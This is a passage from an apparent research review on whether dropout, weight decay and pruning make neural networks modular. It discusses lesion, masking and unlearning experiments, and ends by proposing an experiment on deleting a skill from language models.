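Averages of five runs can hide such outliers. On the polynomial task, the test errors of the unpenalized networks ranged from 0.005 to 0.16, although most were near 0.01. One bad run could account for most of their average of 0.046.

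Small samples also leave the success rates uncertain. If three of five networks score below all their shuffles, a standard 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 15% to 95%. The lower end of the interval is still just under 50% if all five networks do so, and about 70% if ten out of ten do.

The spread between training runs is unknown for the vision transformer, because all the pruned versions of DeiT-III started from the same trained model. Zhang got nearly identical gaps from two ways of recovering accuracy after Wanda pruning, with 0.54 and 0.55 at 70% sparsity and 1.03 for both at 90%. But at 70%, 98.8% of the decisions about which weights to delete were the same in both versions, so this is closer to measuring one network twice than to an independent replication.

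### Networks made clusterable on purpose

Methods designed to increase clusterability can have a much larger effect than dropout. On MNIST, starting from a clusterable initialization lowered the crossing share of pruned MLPs by 26 points, with almost no change in test accuracy. Dropout lowers it by 4 to 5 points, about a sixth as much, so ordinary training achieves only a small part of the possible gain in clusterability.

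A clusterable start had much less effect on CNNs. After pruning, the small CNNs on MNIST had a crossing share of 85% with a clusterable start and 87% without one. With a clusterable start, none of the five small CNNs and none of the VGGs scored below all of their own shuffles.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because Filan and colleagues planted weaker groups in the CNNs. In the MLPs, they made the initial weights within groups 7.7 times as strong as those between groups, on average, but in the CNNs the ratio was only 3.5. Even so, the planted groups in the CNNs should have started with a crossing share of about 72%. After training but before pruning, the best split that the algorithm found in the small CNNs had a crossing share of 88%, so training seems to have erased most of the structure.

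The other deliberate method adds small Laplacian eigenvalues to the loss. In small pruned MLPs trained on shrunken MNIST images, it lowered the crossing share from 59% to 46%, but test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. Before pruning, the networks were less clusterable than their shuffled copies, even though they had been trained directly for clusterability.

### Does regularization cause modularity, and does modularity cause generalization?

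One hypothesis about all these methods is that regularization makes networks modular, and that modularity makes them generalize. Weight penalties and pruning limit connections, so a network should keep only the ones it needs. Dropout disables neurons at random during training, so a network should develop parts that can substitute for one another. A network built from such parts should then perform better on new data, which would explain why these methods reduce overfitting.

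The first half of the thesis is too general. The table shows lower clusterability for VGGs trained with an L2 penalty (both before and after pruning), pruned MLPs trained with L1, and unpruned VGGs trained with dropout. Where dropout raised a modularity score, Lange and colleagues attributed the increase to near-copies of neurons, which are not modules in the ordinary sense.

The most direct test of whether clusterability improves test accuracy is to start training from a clusterable initialization, because this changes clusterability without adding a penalty or noise during training. Doing so lowered the crossing share of pruned Fashion-MNIST networks by 20 percentage points, but test accuracy stayed at 89%. Training accuracy was 98%, so test accuracy had room to improve.

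In the unpruned VGGs, the relationship even runs mostly the wrong way:

| Unpruned VGGs | Crossing share | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 44% | 91.2% | 87.1% |
| No regularization | 68% | 95.8% | 88.2% |
| L2 | 71% | 95.8% | 89.9% |
| Dropout | 74% | 90.4% | 89.6% |

Dropout and L2 improved test accuracy but made these networks less clusterable. Dropout also produced the smallest gap between training and test accuracy. The 2020 paper found that n-cut was roughly independent of accuracy within a single dataset and training method.

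The best defense of modularity is that these tasks are poor tests of its benefits. MNIST test images resemble the training images, so a network can do well without recombining anything it has learned. Lange and colleagues also say it is not obvious that MNIST has a meaningful modular solution. Modules should matter more when a task has separate parts and the test combines them in new ways.

There is some evidence for this narrower claim. Qian and colleagues started some networks with a modular structure that matched the task. These networks coped better with noise and generalized better beyond their training data than networks without the structure. Shi and colleagues found that an L1 penalty produced parts that they could reconnect to compute a rule in a new way. They also cite Wu and colleagues (2026), who kept a learned modular pattern of connections, reset the weights, and found that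 the pattern could improve later learning, particularly in networks with little spare capacity.

But Qian and colleagues' results also expose a gap in the thesis. The benefit appeared in networks that had the right structure from the start. Their penalty needed a lot of data to find the modules, so it was least likely to find them when data was scarce, which is when regularization is supposed to help most.

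A task with separate parts does not guarantee groups in the weights either. Filan and colleagues gave small CNNs two different images at once in separate input channels and trained them to add the two class numbers. Before pruning, the crossing share was only 0.3 to 0.4 points below that of the shuffled copies, and after pruning, no network scored below all its shuffled copies. The mixtures of digits and lines produced n-cuts between those for digits alone and lines alone. They should have produced lower n-cuts than either kind alone if separate regions of a network handled each kind of image.

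### What carries over to current large models

The strongest VGG result required both dropout and pruning. Filan and colleagues wrote in 2021 that dropout was standard practice for such networks but pruning was not. According to Liu and colleagues, the language models BERT, GPT-2 and T5, all from 2018 to 2020, used a dropout rate of 0.1, whereas no dropout is reported for newer open models such as LLaMA.

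Pretraining without dropout may make stored facts slightly easier to change. Liu and colleagues edited facts in BERT models using MEND, a method that changes weights, and succeeded more often in models pretrained without dropout. They found no significant difference with ReFT, which changes internal representations.

Pruning does not appear to be a routine step either. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways to get a language model that needs little computing power to run: training a small model on far more text than would make the best use of the computing power spent on training, or training it to imitate a larger model. Some developers may also prune models before release, but it is unclear how many.

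Weight decay has the least predictable effect on clusterability of the three. The usual coefficient for language models is 0.1, which Kim and colleagues trace to the 2020 paper on GPT-3. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) also calls this value standard and uses it for LLaMA-type models with up to 2 billion parameters. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) uses 0.1 in every pretraining run, both with AdamW and with Muon, a newer optimizer for hidden weight matrices. These are research models, and the settings for the largest commercial models may differ.

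A coefficient of 0.1 is 2,000 times the L2 strength that Filan and colleagues used, and language models also train for longer. The largest model in the Muon comparison has 600 million parameters and trains for up to about 23,000 steps. At a learning rate of 0.001, which Kim and colleagues chose for a model of that size, the product of learning rate, decay coefficient and number of steps is about 2.3, thousands of times the value for the MNIST MLPs before pruning. Adam's uneven shrinkage makes the comparison rough, but the training behind the L2 rows of the table is too different to predict how weight decay affects the groups in a language model.

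The difference may grow as developers run short of new text and repeat what they have. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words), repeated 8 to 16 times. The best weight decay coefficient rose with model size, from 0.8 at 150 million parameters to 3.2 at 600 million and 1.4 billion. With AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001, a weight that gets no updates from the data would shrink by half in about 6,900 steps at a coefficient of 0.1 and about 220 at 3.2.

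Two later papers support this. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that a model with 30 million parameters needed a weight decay coefficient as high as 1.6 when its training data was repeated many times. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) fitted a formula for the extra loss from repeating data, and found that a coefficient of 1.0 reduced the formula's overfitting term by about 70%. All three papers measured how well the models predict text. Nobody appears to have measured how weight decay this strong affects clusterability.

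## What happens when a group of neurons is removed

A low n-cut describes how a network is wired, but removing a capability requires knowing what each group of neurons does. One way to find out is to lesion a group, or silence it in the trained network, and measure which abilities get worse. In small image classifiers, lesioning some groups harms performance much more than lesioning random sets of neurons of the same size, but it rarely lowers accuracy on only one class.

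### Lesions in one pruned network

In *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, Filan and colleagues lesioned an MLP trained on Fashion-MNIST with dropout and pruning by silencing groups of its neurons. They divided the network into ten clusters and split each cluster by layer, because silencing a whole cluster would cause too much damage for the effect to be interpretable. They silenced each piece by setting the incoming weights of its neurons to zero, which leaves each neuron with at most a constant output from its bias. For comparison, they silenced 100 random sets of the same number of neurons in the same layer.

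A piece counted as important if it made up at least 5% of its layer and silencing it lowered test accuracy by more than one percentage point and by more than silencing any of the 100 random sets did. Nine of the 24 pieces qualified. The largest drop, 18.7 points, came from silencing a piece that contained a quarter of the first hidden layer, compared with an average drop of 0.4 points for the random sets. Silencing a piece with 53% of the third layer lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, while silencing random sets of that size slightly raised it on average.

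In the first layer, four pieces made up 94% of the neurons, and silencing any one of them did more damage than silencing any of the random sets of the same size. This can't be only because the clustering put the most influential neurons together, since the four pieces cover almost the whole layer. The result would make sense if each piece held most of the copies of some signal. Silencing a piece would then remove that signal almost entirely, while silencing a random quarter of the layer would leave copies of every signal in place. Dropout would encourage such an arrangement, but the lesion experiments didn't include a network trained without it.

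Filan and colleagues also silenced pairs of important pieces in different layers. In one pair from the same cluster, silencing the third-layer piece alone lowered accuracy by 4.3 points and silencing the fourth-layer piece alone lowered it by 2.8, but silencing both lowered it by 24. In about half of the 28 pairs, the joint drop exceeded the sum of the separate drops by at least a point. Silencing one piece at a time can therefore badly underestimate the effect of silencing a whole cluster.

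The extra loss may have occurred because removing the third-layer piece left the network less able to tolerate any further damage, rather than because the two pieces compensate for each other. With the third-layer piece gone, at least one of 50 random sets of fourth-layer neurons caused as much damage when removed as the fourth-layer piece did.

All these losses are in overall accuracy, so they don't show whether any piece serves a particular kind of clothing.

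### Important groups that do not match classes

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) extended the test to larger classifiers and to individual classes. They used 16 clusters for small networks and 32 for ImageNet models, again split by layer, and compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They measured importance as the fall in overall test accuracy, and class-specificity as the difference between the largest and smallest fall in accuracy among the classes. This difference would be large for a group used only to recognize cats.

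With 19 random groups, a real group can take any of 20 ranks. These correspond to percentiles p of 0.025, 0.075 and so on up to 0.975, with the lowest for a group that scored above all its random counterparts. For the n groups in a network, Hod and colleagues calculated

Fisher statistic = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n.

The value expected by chance is about 0.98. A group that scores above all 19 adds 3.7 to the sum, while one in the middle adds about 0.7, so a few high-scoring groups can produce a high value even when the rest are ordinary.

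To describe the typical group, Hod and colleagues averaged 2x/(x + μ), where x is a real group's score and μ is the average score of its random counterparts. A value of 1 for this effect measure means no difference, and 1.2 corresponds to a score about 50% higher than the random average.

The table shows their results for groups found from the weights of the whole network. An asterisk marks a Fisher statistic significantly above chance after correcting for the number of tests.

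| Network | Importance, Fisher | Importance, effect | Class-specificity, Fisher | Class-specificity, effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 2.13* | 1.12 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | 1.29* | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50* | 0.68 | 2.12* | 0.41 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54* | 1.21 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42* | 0.93 | 1.13 | 0.96 |

All five kinds of network had more highly important groups than expected by chance. But removing a typical group did more damage than removing random groups only in the MLPs and VGG-16. In the CIFAR-10 VGGs, an effect of 0.68 corresponds to about half the damage done by removing a random group. A few groups in those networks were very important, but most were less important than a random group of channels. Grouping neurons by correlated activity instead of by weights gave broadly similar importance results.

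Removal gives much weaker evidence that groups specialize in particular classes. Only the CIFAR-10 VGGs had a larger number of highly class-specific groups than expected, and even in those networks the typical group was far less class-specific than a random one. Scores are low partly because, if removing a group does little harm overall, it can't harm one class much more than another. That doesn't explain the low scores in VGG-16, where removing the typical group did more damage than removing random groups but spread it more evenly over the classes.

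The groups seem to respond to related features of the input. For each group, Hod and colleagues generated an image that excited its neurons as strongly as possible. If one image strongly excites a whole group, the neurons in that group probably detect related features. By this measure, the weight-based groups were more coherent than chance in the MLPs, the CIFAR-10 VGGs, VGG-16 and VGG-19, but not in the small CNNs.

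Another of their experiments illustrates the difference between features and classes. They trained MLPs on images of two half-width digits side by side, with the last digit of the sum as the answer. In the first layer, almost every group responded mainly to one half of the image. Deleting a group that responds to the left half might stop the network from reading the left-hand digit, but would not specifically remove its ability to recognize a 3.

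What the neurons respond to is a poor predictor of which output deleting them would remove, as with the upstream groups of Lange and colleagues.

### The one comparison with regularization

Hod and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 VGGs without regularization, to check whether their results came only from redundant neurons. The regularized networks in the main experiment had both dropout and an L2 penalty.

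| CIFAR-10 VGGs | Importance, Fisher | Importance, effect | Class-specificity, Fisher | Class-specificity, effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout and L2 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 2.12 | 0.41 |
| Neither | 1.27 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

Without regularization, removing a typical group did about as much damage as removing a random one. With regularization, the damage varied more between groups. Some stood out, while removing a typical group did less damage. The differences were less clear for groups found from activations. Hod and colleagues conclude that redundancy can't be the only source of their results, because networks that presumably had less redundancy often scored as high or higher.

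Another possible reason for the inequality is dead channels, which an L2 penalty can produce under Adam. Groups of dead channels would lower the average effect without making the remaining groups more useful. Hod and colleagues changed dropout and L2 together, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

### Searching for the weights behind a function

A different approach is to choose a function and look for the weights that it needs. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás and colleagues did this by training a mask, a list that marks each weight as kept or deleted. They froze the network's weights and gave each one an adjustable probability of being kept, starting at 0.9. They then trained these probabilities to minimize

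(loss on the chosen function) + α × (sum of the log-odds of keeping each weight),

where α sets the pressure to delete. At the end, they kept the weights whose probability was above one half. Because the mask can only keep or delete a weight, it can't adjust the strengths of connections to build a new function, although deletion alone can still change what a network does.

Csordás and colleagues trained networks to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each, so guessing would be right about 1% of the time. The two sums had separate inputs and outputs. After finding a mask that selected the weights for one sum, they reversed it to delete those weights and tested both sums.

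| Network | Weights deleted | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Those for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Those for c + d | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM | Those for a + b | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | Those for c + d | 99% | 2% |

The LSTM, a type of recurrent network, showed a nearly perfect double dissociation, in which each deletion destroyed the ability to compute one sum but spared the other. Although both sums require the same operation, the networks had learned addition twice, once for each set of inputs, instead of reusing one set of weights. This made each copy easy to delete, but removing the ability to add altogether would require finding both.

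When the networks had to add or multiply the same pair of numbers through shared inputs and outputs, the weights used for the two operations overlapped less in the hidden layers than near the input and output. Csordás and colleagues conclude that networks tend to specialize but not to reuse modules. They suggest that sending data from different places to a single module is hard because the same weights must both move and transform the data.

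Poor reuse also makes it harder to specify what to remove. On several kinds of mathematics problem, masks trained on easy examples lost accuracy on hard ones, even though the same rules applied and the full network had learned both. The masks had removed weights that were necessary only for the hard problems. A developer who used simple examples to locate a capability could therefore miss the weights that serve its harder, and perhaps more dangerous, uses.

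### Class-specific weights and dropout

Csordás and colleagues also looked for weights that serve a single class in CIFAR-10 by training one mask on all ten classes and another on nine. They kept the output layer's mask fixed so that training couldn't just disconnect the missing class. They repeated the experiment on the same small CNN trained without dropout, which makes this the most direct evidence here on dropout and removal. For three of the classes, the table gives accuracy on that class under the mask trained on all ten and under the mask trained without it.

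| Class left out | With dropout, ten-class mask | With dropout, nine-class mask | No dropout, ten-class mask | No dropout, nine-class mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 85% | 22% | 82% | 42% |
| Automobile | 90% | 42% | 87% | 59% |
| Bird | 75% | 11% | 68% | 23% |

Accuracy on the other classes hardly fell, and accuracy on similar classes sometimes rose. When the mask left out cats, for example, accuracy on dogs rose by 11 points. ResNet-110, a much deeper CNN trained with weight decay, lost almost all its accuracy on the class the mask left out. There was no version trained without weight decay, so this result doesn't show what weight decay contributed.

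Csordás and colleagues conclude that the network with dropout depends more on class-specific modules. If so, dropout makes it easier to remove a function by removing a group of neurons, despite the worry that dropout leaves copies of that function elsewhere in the network.

Another possible explanation is that the mask suppressed the answer "airplane" as well as deleting airplane detectors. When a mask is trained without airplane images, "airplane" is never the right answer, so making that answer less likely can improve the mask's score. In the network with dropout, the nine-class mask eliminated almost all cases in which the network mistook another object for an airplane. Zhang's vision-transformer experiments support this explanation, because choosing which nodes to keep was enough in those experiments to create a rule that the full model did not follow.

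Dropout could make such suppression easier. A network that has trained with missing neurons can probably lose more weights before its accuracy on the other nine classes falls, which leaves more choices for which weights to mask. Csordás and colleagues' result therefore shows that masking can remove a class more selectively from a network trained with dropout, but not that the network's weights were more modular before masking.

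The experiment also doesn't support deletion by cluster, because its masks select individual weights anywhere in the network and it did not test whether those weights connect a distinct group of neurons. This has not been tested for the task-selective weights that Shi and colleagues found under an L1 penalty either.

### How separate the modules have to be

Béna and Goodman approached the question from the other side, by fixing the wiring and measuring what the modules learned to do. If a fraction p of the possible connections between two equal, fully connected modules exists, then

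Q = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)).

The maximum Q for two modules is 0.5. The networks with one in nine of the cross-connections specialized only weakly. Their Q was 0.4, and 10% of their connections ran between the modules. Strong specialization occurred only in a narrow range of Q near the maximum, because Q is already 0.49 with one in 100 of the cross-connections.

The MNIST MLPs of Filan and colleagues still had a crossing share of 70% after dropout and pruning. They were divided into 12 groups, for which chance is about 92% if groups and weights are equal, compared with 50% for two modules. The crossing share was therefore about 76% of the chance level in the MLPs, but only 20% of it in Béna and Goodman's weakly specialized networks. The ordinary training choices produced far less separation than this experiment required.

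Béna and Goodman measured each module's function in three ways. They tested how well a new readout could identify each digit from one module's activity, how much a readout's performance dropped when they silenced a module, and how strongly a module's activity depended on each digit. All three measures gave similar results.

Factors other than wiring also affected specialization. It was weaker when the two digits tended to be the same, because knowing one then helps predict the other. When both modules received both digits, specialization depended mainly on the modules being too small to recognize both. This gives some reason to expect that limiting a network's resources, as weight penalties and pruning might, encourages specialization, but large networks with spare capacity may still specialize little.

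Specialization also changed while a network processed a single input. Modules with many cross-connections lost much of their specialization as soon as they exchanged information. When the images were noisy and new information kept arriving, they lost more at each step. So a group can appear to support one ability early in a computation and several later, and silencing it throughout would affect them all.

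These networks were small and had only two modules, so the exact threshold for Q shouldn't be applied to a language model. Csordás and colleagues' results also show that functions can use separate weights without the network having separate modules. In a language model too, a modest fall in crossing share is poor evidence that functions have separated.

### Modules trained for the purpose

Training directly for modules can help, but the results are not always clear-cut. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, trained CNNs on 100 ImageNet classes and divided a hidden layer into four blocks. For each image, only the most active block passed on its output. Extra loss terms encouraged a clear choice of block for each image and roughly equal use of the blocks across images. The method didn't use class labels to choose blocks.

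To test the blocks, Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the block it used most, then deleted one block at a time. They did the same to ordinary networks and to networks trained with the clusterability penalty of Golechha and colleagues. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

| Training | Layer | Loss on the block's own classes | Loss on other classes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
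| Ordinary | Second | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Clusterability penalty | Second | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 |
| Competition | Second | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Ordinary | Third | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |
| Clusterability penalty | Third | 24.5 | 10.6 | 13.9 |
| Competition | Third | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |

The ordinary networks serve as a control because their blocks were arbitrary. Deleting a block from their second layer still hurt the classes assigned to it 10.6 points more than the other classes, almost the same gap as with competition. Assigning each class to its most active block is therefore enough to produce some apparent specialization. In the third layer, competition produced a much larger gap than ordinary training. The clusterability penalty also produced large gaps, but most classes depended on only one or two of the four blocks.

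Competition lowered overall accuracy by only about one point in the main comparison. But deleting even its best blocks lowered accuracy on classes assigned to other blocks by an average of 9 points, in networks that were only about 58% accurate to begin with.

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, assigns capabilities to chosen parts of a network in advance. Rossigneux and Haroun describe it as using data-dependent masks to control where gradients can flow. It is better suited to cases where the capability to be removed is known before training, whereas dropout, weight decay and pruning do not control where a capability is learned.

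### Unlearning in pruned networks

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained network behave as though it had never been trained on certain data. The exact method is to retrain without that data, which takes a lot of computation, so most research is on approximations that take less. *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed pruning the network before unlearning.

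Their theoretical argument concerns gradient ascent, which changes the weights so as to raise the loss on the unwanted data. For a single training example, they bound the distance between the resulting weights and those of a retrained network by an expression proportional to

η² × t × ‖m ⊙ (θₜ − θ₀)‖ × σ(m).

Here η is the learning rate, t is the number of training steps, and θₜ − θ₀ is the change in the weights during training. The mask m is 1 for a surviving weight and 0 for a pruned one, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and σ(m) is the largest curvature of the loss among the surviving weights. Pruning removes entries from θₜ − θ₀, so the bound falls if everything else stays the same. But the bound is an upper limit on the error, not an estimate of it, and the surviving weights might move further in a pruned network.

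Jia and colleagues found more direct support in experiments. They used magnitude pruning on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, then tried to make it forget one class. One of the simplest methods, continuing to train on only the other nine classes, was the least effective in the unpruned network but worked much better above 90% sparsity. Pruning also brought the results of the other approximate methods closer to those of full retraining. At 99% sparsity, better forgetting came with some loss of accuracy on the remaining data.

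Jia and colleagues also added a penalty that encourages sparsity during unlearning, and report a 77% gain in how well continued training makes the network forget. So a sparsity penalty may help during removal even if it did not make the original network modular.

These results favor pruning, but not for the reason that clusterability research would suggest. Unlearning changed weights throughout the network rather than deleting a group of neurons. In Zhang's vision transformer, pruning left the circuits for different classes as entangled as before. A pruned network may forget more easily because it has little spare capacity, so training on nine classes overwrites the weights it used for the tenth. Zhang's finding that pruned networks are fragile fits this explanation.

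Jia and colleagues measured running time, accuracy on the forgotten, remaining and test data, and how well an attacker could tell that the forgotten examples had been in the training set. None of these measurements shows how quickly the network would relearn the class if trained on it again.

The attacker test may also be unreliable. *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that a small change in the mix of training and test examples used to build the attack could move its result almost anywhere between 0 and 1. Accuracy on a forgotten class doesn't have this problem, but a network can misclassify examples of a class while keeping most of what it learned about that class.

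Xiao and colleagues raise the further difficulty that the choice of pruned weights might itself preserve traces of the unwanted data. They pruned two ResNet-18s, one trained on all the data and the other trained without 5% of it. At 60% sparsity, the sets of pruned weights overlapped by only about 58%. They take this as evidence that which weights are pruned depends on the deleted data.

That number needs a control. If it is the share of one network's pruned weights that are also missing from the other, two random patterns would overlap by 60%. Different random choices during training could then explain the result, even if deleting the data had no effect. Pruning the network twice on the same data, with different random choices, would show how much overlap to expect.

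Their proposed remedy, un-pruning, restores pruned weights with new values, applies an unlearning method and prunes again. They used KL divergence to compare the resulting weight distribution with that of a network retrained and pruned without the unwanted data. At 95% sparsity, un-pruning with the best of six unlearning methods reduced the divergence from 21.8 to 15.1, while four of the six hardly changed it. Even if the pattern of zeros holds traces of unwanted data, these methods mostly fail to bring it close to the pattern that retraining produces.

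### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would vary all three training choices and then attempt the same removal in every network. Researchers could train language models of about 100 million parameters with dropout rates of 0 and 0.1 and AdamW weight decay of 0, 0.1 and 1. Ten runs of each combination would give 60 networks. They could then make two copies of each network and train both for the same number of additional steps, gradually pruning one to 70% sparsity. Comparing the copies would separate the effect of pruning from that of extra training.

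The target should be a skill whose examples are easy to identify, such as writing in one of several programming languages. For each combination of settings, the researchers would also train a few models on text without that language. These models would provide a baseline for complete removal, including how long the skill takes to learn from scratch.

Before clustering, researchers should rescale all neurons by a common rule where the architecture allows it, so that differences in scale don't change the groups. They would use one set of examples to choose the cluster whose deletion harms the target skill most relative to other skills, and another set to measure the damage. Comparing this damage with the effect of deleting hundreds of random groups with the same size, layers and total weight would be a stricter test than using 19 groups matched only for size and layer.

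Another control should ignore clusters and delete the same number of neurons, chosen one at a time for their effect on the target. If this works as well as deleting a cluster, clusterability doesn't help with removal, however low the n-cut is. Dividing the neurons into arbitrary blocks, as in Rossigneux and Haroun's ordinary networks, would show how much of the apparent specialization comes from choosing the best of several groups.

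The researchers would need to test the target skill on hard and unusual examples as well as easy ones, and test other programming languages separately from general text. They should then retrain each damaged network on text without the target language, to see whether the skill returns by itself, and separately on small amounts of the target language, to count how many examples it needs to recover. If dropout leaves hidden copies of the skill, networks trained with dropout should recover it faster than models never taught the language learn it. If pruning helps only by removing spare capacity, deleting a cluster from a pruned network should damage the other languages too.

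Settings should be compared using models that perform similarly on general text, since a weak model has less performance to lose. Each training run should count as one observation, because groups within a network depend on one another. The case for deleting clusters would be strong if, in nearly all of the ten runs of some combination, deletion reduced the target skill to the level of models that were never taught it, did less harm elsewhere than deleting neurons chosen one at a time, and left the skill about as slow to relearn as it was to learn the first time.
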